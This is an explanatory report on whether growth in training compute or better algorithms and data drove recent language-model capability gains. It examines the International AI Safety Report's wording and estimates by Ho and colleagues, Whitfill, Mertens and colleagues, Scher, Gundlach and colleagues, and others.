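# Is compute scaling the main driver of recent AI capability gains?

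## What the claim says and how it can be measured

Compute scaling means training artificial intelligence (AI) models with more and more computation, usually by making the models larger and giving them more data. In 2010 a notable machine learning model took around 10^15 arithmetic operations to train. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of around 10^25, ten billion times as many, for Inflection-2, the largest model with a published figure by 2023. AI also became much more capable over this period. The best language model of 2019 could not reliably write a coherent paragraph. Five years later, its successors could write short computer programs and came close to graduate-level experts on some science questions.

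Many researchers attribute most of the recent improvement in AI to growth in computation. The alternative explanation is better methods, such as better model designs and cleaner data. Researchers agree that computation grew and methods improved, but they dispute how much each contributed and whether their effects can be separated.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), which governments commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, contains the best-known official version of the claim. It says that developers have rapidly improved general-purpose AI (AI that can do a wide variety of tasks) "mostly through 'scaling'". Its examples are yearly growth of about 4x in the computation used for training and 2.5x in the size of training datasets.

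The passage is well known but ambiguous. It defines scaling, in a parenthesis, as the growth of training resources, but the same sentence adds that developers "refined existing approaches to use those resources more efficiently". The claim could therefore mean that extra resources produced most of the gains, or that extra resources and steady refinement together did so, with no need for a conceptual breakthrough. Only the first reading sets compute against better methods, and it is the one people usually have in mind when they argue about the claim. The vocabulary is still current. The full title of Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*, published in 2026, includes "The Scaling Era", although Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarised its message as scaling hitting limits.

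### Training, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, training software gives the model a stretch of text, such as the first 500 words of an encyclopedia article, and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely, and repeats this process an enormous number of times.

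Developers train models in stages. The first stage, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text taken mostly from the internet. It takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips and has usually used the most computation. In post-training, which covers everything after that, developers use worked examples, human feedback or rewards for correct answers to teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out tasks.

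Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip, which is a different thing.) For pre-training there is a handy approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, take over from earlier work:

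C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

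This is why one number, C, can represent both model size and data. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles C. The two growth rates in the January 2025 claim therefore overlap, and adding data to compute as a further driver would count it twice. Compute growth of 4x a year already includes data growth of 2.5x a year, which leaves about 4 / 2.5 = 1.6x for model size. This estimate is rough because the two rates may not describe exactly the same models.

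To measure how compute affects performance, researchers usually use loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text, and a lower average means better prediction. Some papers instead use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

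Loss is an attractive measure because it falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows, a relationship researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws. But it differs from what most people mean by capability. A given drop in loss does not translate into a known gain at mathematics or programming, and Bengio and colleagues treat loss only as a proxy.

### How the official wording changed

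The review's account of what drives progress has changed since the interim report of May 2024. The interim report credited recent advances "mostly" to increasing training resources "and refining existing algorithms", which has the same ambiguity as the later version. Further on, it made a firmer claim, that many AI researchers agree scaling drove most of the increase in capabilities, but this describes opinion in the field and is not a measurement.

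The January 2025 edition has the famous phrase in its executive summary. But its chapter on future capabilities lists scaling compute and data, along with refining algorithms, as the primary drivers, without ranking them. People who quote the summary as an official finding that compute mattered more than algorithms are relying on the stronger of the document's two statements.

Nine months later, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) shifted the emphasis in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, writing that new training techniques and enhancements at the time of use had primarily driven the latest advances, "rather than simply training larger models". They were referring to reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Elsewhere in the update, they more cautiously credited the new techniques only "in significant part". They also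 noted that pre-training still mattered, and that the four largest training runs up to then had all produced models published in 2025.

The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Its wording is milder than the October update's. It attributes improvements since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and extra computation at the time of use, rather than to model size alone. It still attributes most of the improvement in the decade before that to larger training runs.

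So the review has not retracted the original claim about the earlier years. It has mainly changed the period under discussion. The first two editions explain several years of progress, while the later two concentrate on roughly the latest year. The new techniques can also use extra compute. For example, a model that writes long chains of reasoning uses more computation on every question. This is inference scaling, which falls outside training compute as defined above.

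### Measuring compute's share

Comparing compute with better methods requires a common unit, usually the amount of compute that the better methods save. If a new training recipe reaches the same loss as the old one with a tenth of the FLOP, software efficiency has risen 10x. Software progress here means any improvement in algorithms or data quality that raises software efficiency; Ho and colleagues call it algorithmic progress. The saving from a single innovation is called its compute-equivalent gain, so an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2.

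Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. It is the amount of compute that a developer who still used the old methods would have needed to match the new model. The simplest measure of compute's share of progress is then:

compute's share = log(growth in training compute) / log(growth in effective compute)

If training compute grows 100x and software efficiency grows 10x over some period, effective compute grows 1,000x. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3, so compute's share of the growth is two thirds and software's is one third. Any other base gives the same shares.

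Each factor's contribution is measured in logarithms because compute and software multiply, and on a linear scale their shares would depend on which is counted first. For example, if compute grows 100-fold and software efficiency grows 10-fold, effective compute rises from 1 unit to 1,000. If compute is counted first, it adds 99 units and software adds 900, so software appears to account for 90% of the gain. If software is counted first, it adds 9 units and compute adds 990, so compute appears to account for 99%. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributes two factors of ten and software contributes one, in either order.

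Using this formula, Ho and colleagues put compute's share at slightly under two thirds for language models between 2014 and 2023. The last column below shows the same calculation with the growth rates from the official review, and does not appear in any of the editions.

| Edition | Growth in training compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Implied share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
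| Interim report, May 2024 | 4x | 1.5x to 3x | 56% to 77% |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 4x | 3x | 56% |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | 5x | 2x to 6x | 47% to 70% |

On these numbers, "mostly" was fair in 2024 and slightly too strong in January 2025, when the 3x was marked as more uncertain than the other rates. The 2026 range includes values at which compute contributes less than half. The table does not establish a trend, because the 5x covers only the most compute-intensive models and the efficiency range is very wide. But compute's lead is small enough that a revised estimate of software progress could erase it.

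The official review is not an independent check on the academic work either. The efficiency rate in the January 2025 edition is based on a finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of language modelling halves about every eight months, which is also the central result of Ho and colleagues. Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu, who were joint first authors on that paper, were both in the edition's writing group. This overlap is not improper, since few people are experts on such a narrow question, but it means that the agreement between the two documents adds little evidence.

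The formula counts only methods that reach the same performance with less compute. The interim report mentions advances that don't fit this description well, such as models that can take in much longer documents and post-training methods that let models use software tools. An accounting based on pre-training loss leaves these out. The formula also treats the two factors as independent, as if a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at one scale would do the same at any scale.

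### Three meanings of "main driver"

In the accounting sense, the main driver is the factor with the larger share of the growth in effective compute. The formula measures these shares, and in the toy case compute has the larger share.

A different question is how much of the progress would have been lost without each factor. If the two factors are independent, the answer matches their shares. Without the extra compute, the toy case keeps only the 10x from software, which is a third of the progress on the logarithmic scale. But suppose the new methods work well only in large training runs, and at the old scale would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 instead of 10. Without the growth in compute, effective compute would then have risen 2x instead of 1,000x, and 90% of the progress would have been lost, far more than compute's two-thirds share.

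The gains from compute can also depend on new methods. Suppose the old methods could not use much more compute well, so a 100x larger budget would have been worth only 5x. Then progress without the new methods would have been 5x, and about 77% of the actual progress would have vanished. This supposition and the previous one can both hold, in which case most of the gains depended on compute and most also depended on software. The percentages need not add up to 100, so the question of which one was the main driver may have no answer in this sense.

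Most leading AI systems still use the transformer, a model design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate how much compute it saves, but note that this estimate could understate its importance if the transformer also made it easier for developers to use more compute productively. In that case, some of the progress that the accounting attributes to compute would not have been possible without the transformer.

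The remaining sense concerns the latest change in pace. Suppose that compute grows 10x every year, and that software efficiency grows 2x in one year and 4x in the next. Effective compute grows 20x and then 40x. Compute has the larger share in both years, 77% and then 62%, but it contributes nothing to the acceleration because its own growth rate stays the same. In this example, software explains why AI suddenly began to improve faster, even though compute accounts for most of the improvement.

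This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the editions. The January edition's "mostly through 'scaling'" describes several years of accumulated progress, whereas Clare and colleagues were explaining what was new in 2025. Both statements can be true, so the October update does not refute the January one. The January statement must still be judged against estimates of how fast software improved.

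## How Ho et al. estimated compute's share

The best-known estimate of how fast software improved comes from Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They collected results published between 2012 and 2023, rather than training new models, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its publication date. The date lets them measure software progress. If a newer model predicts text better than an older one with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data, they attribute the difference to better methods.

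### The data and the formula

The results are perplexity scores on three standard test sets. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older collection, largely of newspaper text. Ho and colleagues found more than 400 models with scores, mostly in about 200 papers, and ran the tests themselves for 25 models. They also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size, and about 231 models had all the required data.

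Their starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.083, for example, doubling the number of parameters lowers the second term by 5.6%.

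This law holds for one fixed set of methods. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. If β′ is 0.69, effective data doubles every year, so a 2020 model learns as much from one billion tokens as a 2019 model learns from two billion. Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rate of software efficiency is the sum of the two rates, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every (ln 2)/(α′ + β′) years.

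In the published fit, α′ is close to zero and β′ is about 1.27, which gives a halving time of six to seven months. Almost all the measured progress therefore appears to come from better use of data. Ho later warned in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters, although the combined rate was more stable.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula, which differed in what they allowed to vary and in how strongly they penalised extreme values. They chose among them by leave-one-out cross-validation. This means fitting a version to every model except one, predicting the missing one, and repeating the exercise until each model has had its turn. The version they preferred has separate values of A and B for each test set, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It explains about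 91% of the variation in held-out results. (Another version predicted slightly better, but it had more parameters and gave a different rate for each test set.)

The comparison also supports the idea that methods improved. In the preprint by Ho and colleagues, versions with no software progress had a prediction error of at least 0.063, against 0.049 for the preferred version. A version in which better methods changed only the exponents predicted no better than those with no software progress. Ho and colleagues took this as a sign that the exponents had changed little.

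### From halving time to compute's share

Ho and colleagues' main result is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. These figures come from the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They correspond to an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 64x.

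The first preprint gave a much narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, even though it was a 95% interval. Most of the difference arises because the preprint's headline interval covers only the preferred version of the formula, while the published one pools many versions and so includes uncertainty about which formula is right. Ho and colleagues also updated their data between the two.

To get from a halving time to compute's share, they extended the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. At one halving every 7.5 months, the median across all versions, software progress was worth about 22,000x more compute. They put the growth in physical compute at about 1,000,000x. The log-share formula then gives:

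log(1,000,000) / log(1,000,000 × 22,000) = 6 / 10.34 = 58%

Ho et al. describe compute's share as "slightly under two-thirds", which is a little higher. That fits better with the 62% implied by a chart in the published paper, which shows physical compute growing 17 million-fold. But they also write that compute doubled roughly every six months, which over nine years gives growth of only about 260,000x and a share of 56%.

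These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about software. Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving of 22,000x, or even 10,000x, anywhere in their data. Early researchers did not train enormous models with the old methods, so today's models have no direct comparison. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues compared models that reached nearly the same loss in different years. Compute requirements halved every 11.7 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, and every 16.6 months for models that matched ALiBi, a later model. Each comparison used a handful of models, and Ho and colleagues did not rely on these comparisons.

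The table below applies each halving time to the full nine years and assumes that physical compute grew 1,000,000x. The shares and all the software gains except the 22,000x are calculated from Ho et al.'s figures.

| Basis for the halving time | Halving time | Software gain, 2014 to 2023 | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast end of the published interval | 2 months | about 2 × 10^16 | 27% |
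| Preferred version of the formula | 6.1 months | about 210,000x | 53% |
| Median of all versions | 7.5 months | about 22,000x | 58% |
| Models matching Megatron-LM | 11.7 months | about 600x | 68% |
| Models matching ALiBi | 16.6 months | about 90x | 75% |
| Slow end of the published interval | 22 months | about 30x | 80% |

Compute has the larger share if the halving time is longer than about 5.4 months. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the very fast rates, and a saving of 10^16 is hard to believe. But the 90% interval for their preferred version is 3.3 to 11.3 months, so the halving time could be on either side of 5.4 months. The data favour compute as the larger factor but don't establish that it is.

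### The Shapley decomposition

The more famous figure, that scaling produced 60% to 95% of the gains, comes from a second calculation with the same fitted formula. This calculation uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had already applied the technique to image recognition in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* and found that algorithms and compute were about equally important.

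The technique averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of counting, because the contribution can depend on the order. In the earlier example, compute's share on a linear scale was either 10% or 99%, depending on which factor was counted first, so its Shapley share is the average of the two, about 55%. The result still depends on the choice of scale, since compute's share in the same example is 67% with logarithms.

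Ho and colleagues divided the predicted fall in perplexity between an older and a newer model among four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. There are 24 orders in which to add four factors. For each order, the calculation begins with the older model, switches the factors one at a time to the newer model's values, and records how far each switch lowers perplexity. A factor's share is its average contribution over all 24 orders, divided by the total fall. The Ho and colleagues preprint includes these two comparisons:

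| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

An RNN, or recurrent neural network, reads text one token at a time, and an LSTM is a type of RNN that retains information for longer. Scaling accounts for 12.7 + 46.5 = 59% of the improvement from the RNN to the LSTM, and software accounts for 41%. From the 2018 transformer to OpenAI's GPT-3, scaling accounts for 56.8 + 35.9 = 93% and software for 7%. The published version of the paper has a slightly different fit, which changes scaling's share to 57% for the first pair of models and leaves it at 93% for the second.

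The preprint has twelve such comparisons, all between pairs of the same six models. The lowest scaling share is the 59% above, and the highest is 95%, from the transformer to GPT-2. The headline range therefore shows how the answer varies with the choice of models rather than a margin of error, and the calculation ignores uncertainty in the fitted formula. In the results section of the published version, Ho and colleagues call the shares "illustrative" and write that the analysis "weakly" supports the conclusion that compute mattered more. Their closing list of findings and Epoch AI's summary for general readers both give the 60% to 95% range without either qualification, though both list other limitations.

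Scaling's share is much higher than 58% in most of the comparisons, partly because of which models are compared. The 58% reflects two smooth trends over nine years, while the two comparisons with the highest shares both begin with the 2018 transformer. After that, developers increased compute very quickly, and software had only a few years to improve.

The two calculations also differ because the log share divides growth in effective compute, in which every doubling counts equally, while the Shapley shares divide the fall in perplexity, to which some doublings contribute more than others. In the published fit, doubling the parameters lowers the parameter term by 5.6%, while doubling the data lowers the data term by only 2.1%. Nearly all the measured software progress acts like extra data, so it lowers perplexity less per doubling than larger models do.

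Scaling's share is higher in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think this is more likely because spending on compute accelerated than because software progress slowed. They tested whether the rate of software progress changed after various cutoff years between 2016 and 2020 and found that, if anything, it was slightly faster afterwards.

### Weak points

Developers tended to adopt better methods and larger training runs at the same time. The effects of the two can be separated statistically only because they did not rise in perfect step, and their correlation helps explain the wide intervals.

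Data quality is another difficulty, because the formula includes only the number of tokens. If developers replace poor text with good text, the gain counts as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data, without increasing the total, cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. This is a 32% fall, compared with the roughly 10% they estimate for a year of software progress. Some of the gain probably came from training on text that resembled the test. Counting better data as algorithmic progress does not undermine the comparison between compute and everything else, because better data is an alternative to more compute, but it makes "algorithms" a misleading name for the remainder.

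The study also leaves out post-training, so it understates software's contribution to the capabilities that users see. Like the log-share formula, it doesn't account for how scale might affect the amount of compute a method saves, although Ho and colleagues expected some innovations to help large models more than small ones.

### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this could seriously distort the result, because developers decide how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

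If developers with better methods also use more data, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole advantage to data. It then overstates the benefit of data and understates software progress. But a company with better methods may be able to stay ahead of its competitors with less data, in which case the formula overstates software progress. Whitfill considered both patterns plausible.

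To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and years from Ho et al.'s data, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warned against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on the assumed variation in methods between developers.

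There is some evidence about the direction of the bias. Controlled experiments, in which researchers keep the methods fixed, put the exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. They divided by β to calculate the rate of software progress, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that they overstated that rate about ninefold. If so, the software gain over nine years would be about 3x instead of 22,000x, and the objection would strengthen the case for compute, raising its share from 58% to about 93%. If the bias runs the other way and is as large as in the simulation, compute's share falls to about a third.

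The ninefold figure is weak evidence, as Whitfill acknowledged, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason, which Ho and colleagues had suggested, is that most of their models fall within a range of compute where it is hard to tell a high exponent from a low one.

Whitfill's own equations also suggest that selection cannot explain the whole gap. In them, a correlation that lowers the estimate of β also raises the estimate of yearly progress, and raises it more when datasets grow faster. If selection alone had lowered β from 0.37 to 0.04, dataset growth of only about 12% a year would account for all the software progress that Ho and colleagues measured. Datasets for leading models grew about 2.5x a year, so true software progress would have been negative, which is not credible.

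Ho accepted the criticism in the Epoch AI essay, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still believes that software efficiency grows severalfold each year, partly because different estimation methods give similar answers. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, since the methods mostly use the same kind of observational data and, as the essay says, share similar weaknesses. The essay also makes a more direct comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year.

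### A second statistical test

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally good. (Neil Thompson was also an author of the 2024 study.) They analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Their regression is:

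logit(score) = constant + b × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. The period effect captures progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to one model. Dividing an effect by b converts it into an equivalent amount of compute.

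Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance. Differences between developers explain 14% to 18%, and nearly half is specific to individual models. Between the first and last periods, progress shared across developers improved performance as much as 7.5 times more compute would have. That is roughly 3.5 times a year, close to Ho and colleagues' rate. The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models, many of them small, performed as if they had 60 times as much compute as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of this advantage may come from the compute used to train larger "teacher" models, which is not counted when a developer trains a small model on their output.

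The developer effects partly address Whitfill's objection because they remove lasting differences in quality between companies, though not differences between models from the same company. At the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. The results could still be biased if the more efficient models tended to be larger or smaller than the others.

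Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. They compare the top model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and developer effects +0.3, while the model-specific remainder was 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5. Because compute's contribution exceeds the total rise, scaling alone could account for the entire improvement.

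This result depends heavily on the two models chosen. GPT-4.5's training compute is an outside estimate, and when Mertens and colleagues excluded such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the top model and compute's contribution fell to +1.5, still about twice that of shared progress. They also left out reasoning models, but found that including the ten in their data made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale.

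The starting point matters even more. OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 70B, so Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier in 2023. Compute grew about 5,000x in the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. At the official review's rate of 4x to 5x a year, leading models' compute would have grown only about 10x in that time. With shared progress of 7.5x, compute's share under the log-share formula is 81% if compute grew 5,000x, but only 53% if it grew 10x. The 53% figure is close to what Ho and colleagues' preferred formula implies for the previous decade.

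## How fast software improved, and how much of that needed more compute

Training compute has been growing about 4x a year, and Ho and colleagues estimated that software improved 3x a year. By these figures, compute contributed slightly more to progress than software did. In several later estimates, software contributed more.

Ho's best guess in the February 2026 Epoch AI essay is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes post-training. It is a judgement Ho made after collecting published estimates, whose error bars ran from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho warned that the guess could change from one day to the next. The table shows what different rates would mean for compute's share if training compute grows 4x a year.

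| Growth in software efficiency per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|
| 2x (low end of Ho's interval) | 67% |
| 3x (the 2024 estimate) | 56% |
| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 38% |
| 50x (high end of Ho's interval) | 26% |

If the best guess is right, software has recently contributed more than compute. This would not contradict the result for 2014 to 2023, because software progress may have sped up since then, as Ho thinks possible. The guess also draws partly on studies of how quickly developers catch up with existing models, rather than how quickly the best models improve.

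### Catching up

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher used the scores of models released between March 2023 and September 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher picked out every model that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the decline in compute. The compute needed fell 16x a year at the median threshold and about 60x a year in a weighted average across thresholds.

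The individual rates range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. Without the threshold that produced the 30,000x rate, the weighted average drops sharply, to about 25x. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that threshold, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less compute. As Scher points out, nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. Scher expects an overall rate of 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

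All these figures measure how much less it takes to repeat what someone has already done. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models for a given amount of compute. Scher draws this distinction and gives reasons why catching up may be faster. Followers can use the existing model to generate training data for a smaller one, which is called distillation when the smaller model learns directly from the larger one's outputs. They also know that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how the first developer achieved it.

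Suppose a company spends 10^26 FLOP on a new model, and a year later a competitor matches it with 10^25 FLOP by training on the first model's output. The compute needed to reach that level of capability has fallen tenfold. But the first company cannot use the same method to make its next model ten times as efficient, because no stronger model exists for it to learn from.

The difference is large. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was worth 7.5x more compute, while the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50x. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000x. The larger numbers are useful for predicting how soon a cheap model will match today's best, but they do not belong in the log-share formula for frontier models. Because Ho's 10x relies partly on estimates of this kind, the 38% in the table may understate compute's share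 at the frontier.

Scher's method also ignores inference scaling, which makes reasoning models look cheap to train for the scores they get.

### Gains that grow with scale

Even an accurate rate for the frontier would leave open how much of the software progress would have happened without more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, approached this by looking for the particular innovations behind the 22,000x software gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred. Unlike most researchers in this debate, they trained models themselves. (Neil Thompson is an author of this paper too.)

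Ablation experiments measure the value of a component by removing it or replacing it with an older version. One set of these experiments, in a small transformer, tested five kinds of component, including the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters, and the method of representing word order. Most of the newer versions cut the compute needed for a given loss by less than 2x. All the innovations together, including replacing the LSTM with the transformer, cut it by 7.9x. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7x, so combining savings reported in separate papers is likely to overstate the total.

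Gundlach and colleagues also included three gains from other research: about 3x from better datasets, 2x from mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), and 1.6x from better ways of dividing text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76x, which is 290 times too small to explain the 22,000x.

Their explanation for the gap is that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. To test this, they trained LSTMs and modern transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute:

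Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove. With ten times more compute, the removable part falls by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

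Most of the other innovations, by contrast, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested. They also trained a "retro" transformer, with four of its components returned to roughly their 2017 form. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's 0.093.

They identified one other scale-dependent innovation, by calculation instead of experiment. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published scaling laws and advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla work of 2022 showed that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Following the old advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more as they grew. The estimated saving assumes that developers had followed the old advice, which is unclear for many models.

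Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 3,360x. The first two, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. Better data or untested innovations might explain the remaining 6.5x gap to 22,000x.

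These numbers can be used to estimate how much progress would have been lost without each factor. If training compute grew 1,000,000x, from about 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP, while software improvements came to cut the compute needed by 3,360x, then effective compute grew about 3.4 billion-fold, and compute accounts for 63% of that growth on a log scale. But Gundlach and colleagues put the total software gain at 10^16 FLOP at only about 20x. Without the growth in compute, effective compute would therefore have risen only 20x, and 86% of the progress would have been lost. Without the software improvements, 37% would have been lost. By this measure, compute looks much more like the main driver than its 63% share suggests, provided that the curves really do extend that far.

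### Choosing a baseline

If an innovation saves more compute at larger scales, the measured rate of software progress depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models that use more compute each year but the same methods after the first year. Compared with LSTMs, these models appear to become 63% more efficient each year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the compute saving is always 2x, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

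Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concluded that the eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact of this kind. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. The post relies heavily on results from Gundlach and colleagues, so it is not independent support for them, and Byrnes describes it as a quick post by a non-expert.

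One reader made a good objection to Byrnes. The dataset of Ho and colleagues includes many models from after 2018, which vary in date and compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the regression should have found no progress among them. It did find progress, but this is weak evidence because date and compute are correlated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, has a related limitation. It assumes that software gains are the same at every scale because there wasn't enough data to test this.

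The effect of the baseline also depends on how often researchers update it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company's researchers conclude that efficiency has risen about 3.3x. To remove the effect of growing compute, they could instead ask how the 2026 methods perform with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that performance, the gain at constant scale is 2.5x.

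The bias in this example is modest because compute grew only 3x between the measurements. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months. If so, their internal figures would overstate software progress only slightly, and scale dependence would be a weak reason to dismiss a company's report of rapid progress over the past year, although the companies have not published the data needed to check. The bias remains a problem for totals measured against the LSTMs of a decade ago.

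Byrnes suspects a different error in such reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4x a year. Byrnes notes that seven years at this rate would yield about 16,000x and finds that implausible, although Amodei was describing the current rate and thought it had risen. Byrnes suggests that double counting partly explains the high estimate. Suppose a company buys more chips, but the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so it uses 40% of the chips' capacity instead of 60%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they may record a 1.5x software gain, but anyone who measures the growth in compute has already counted that gain.

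### Problems with the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying their results to leading models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. A pattern that holds for small models may not hold at that scale.

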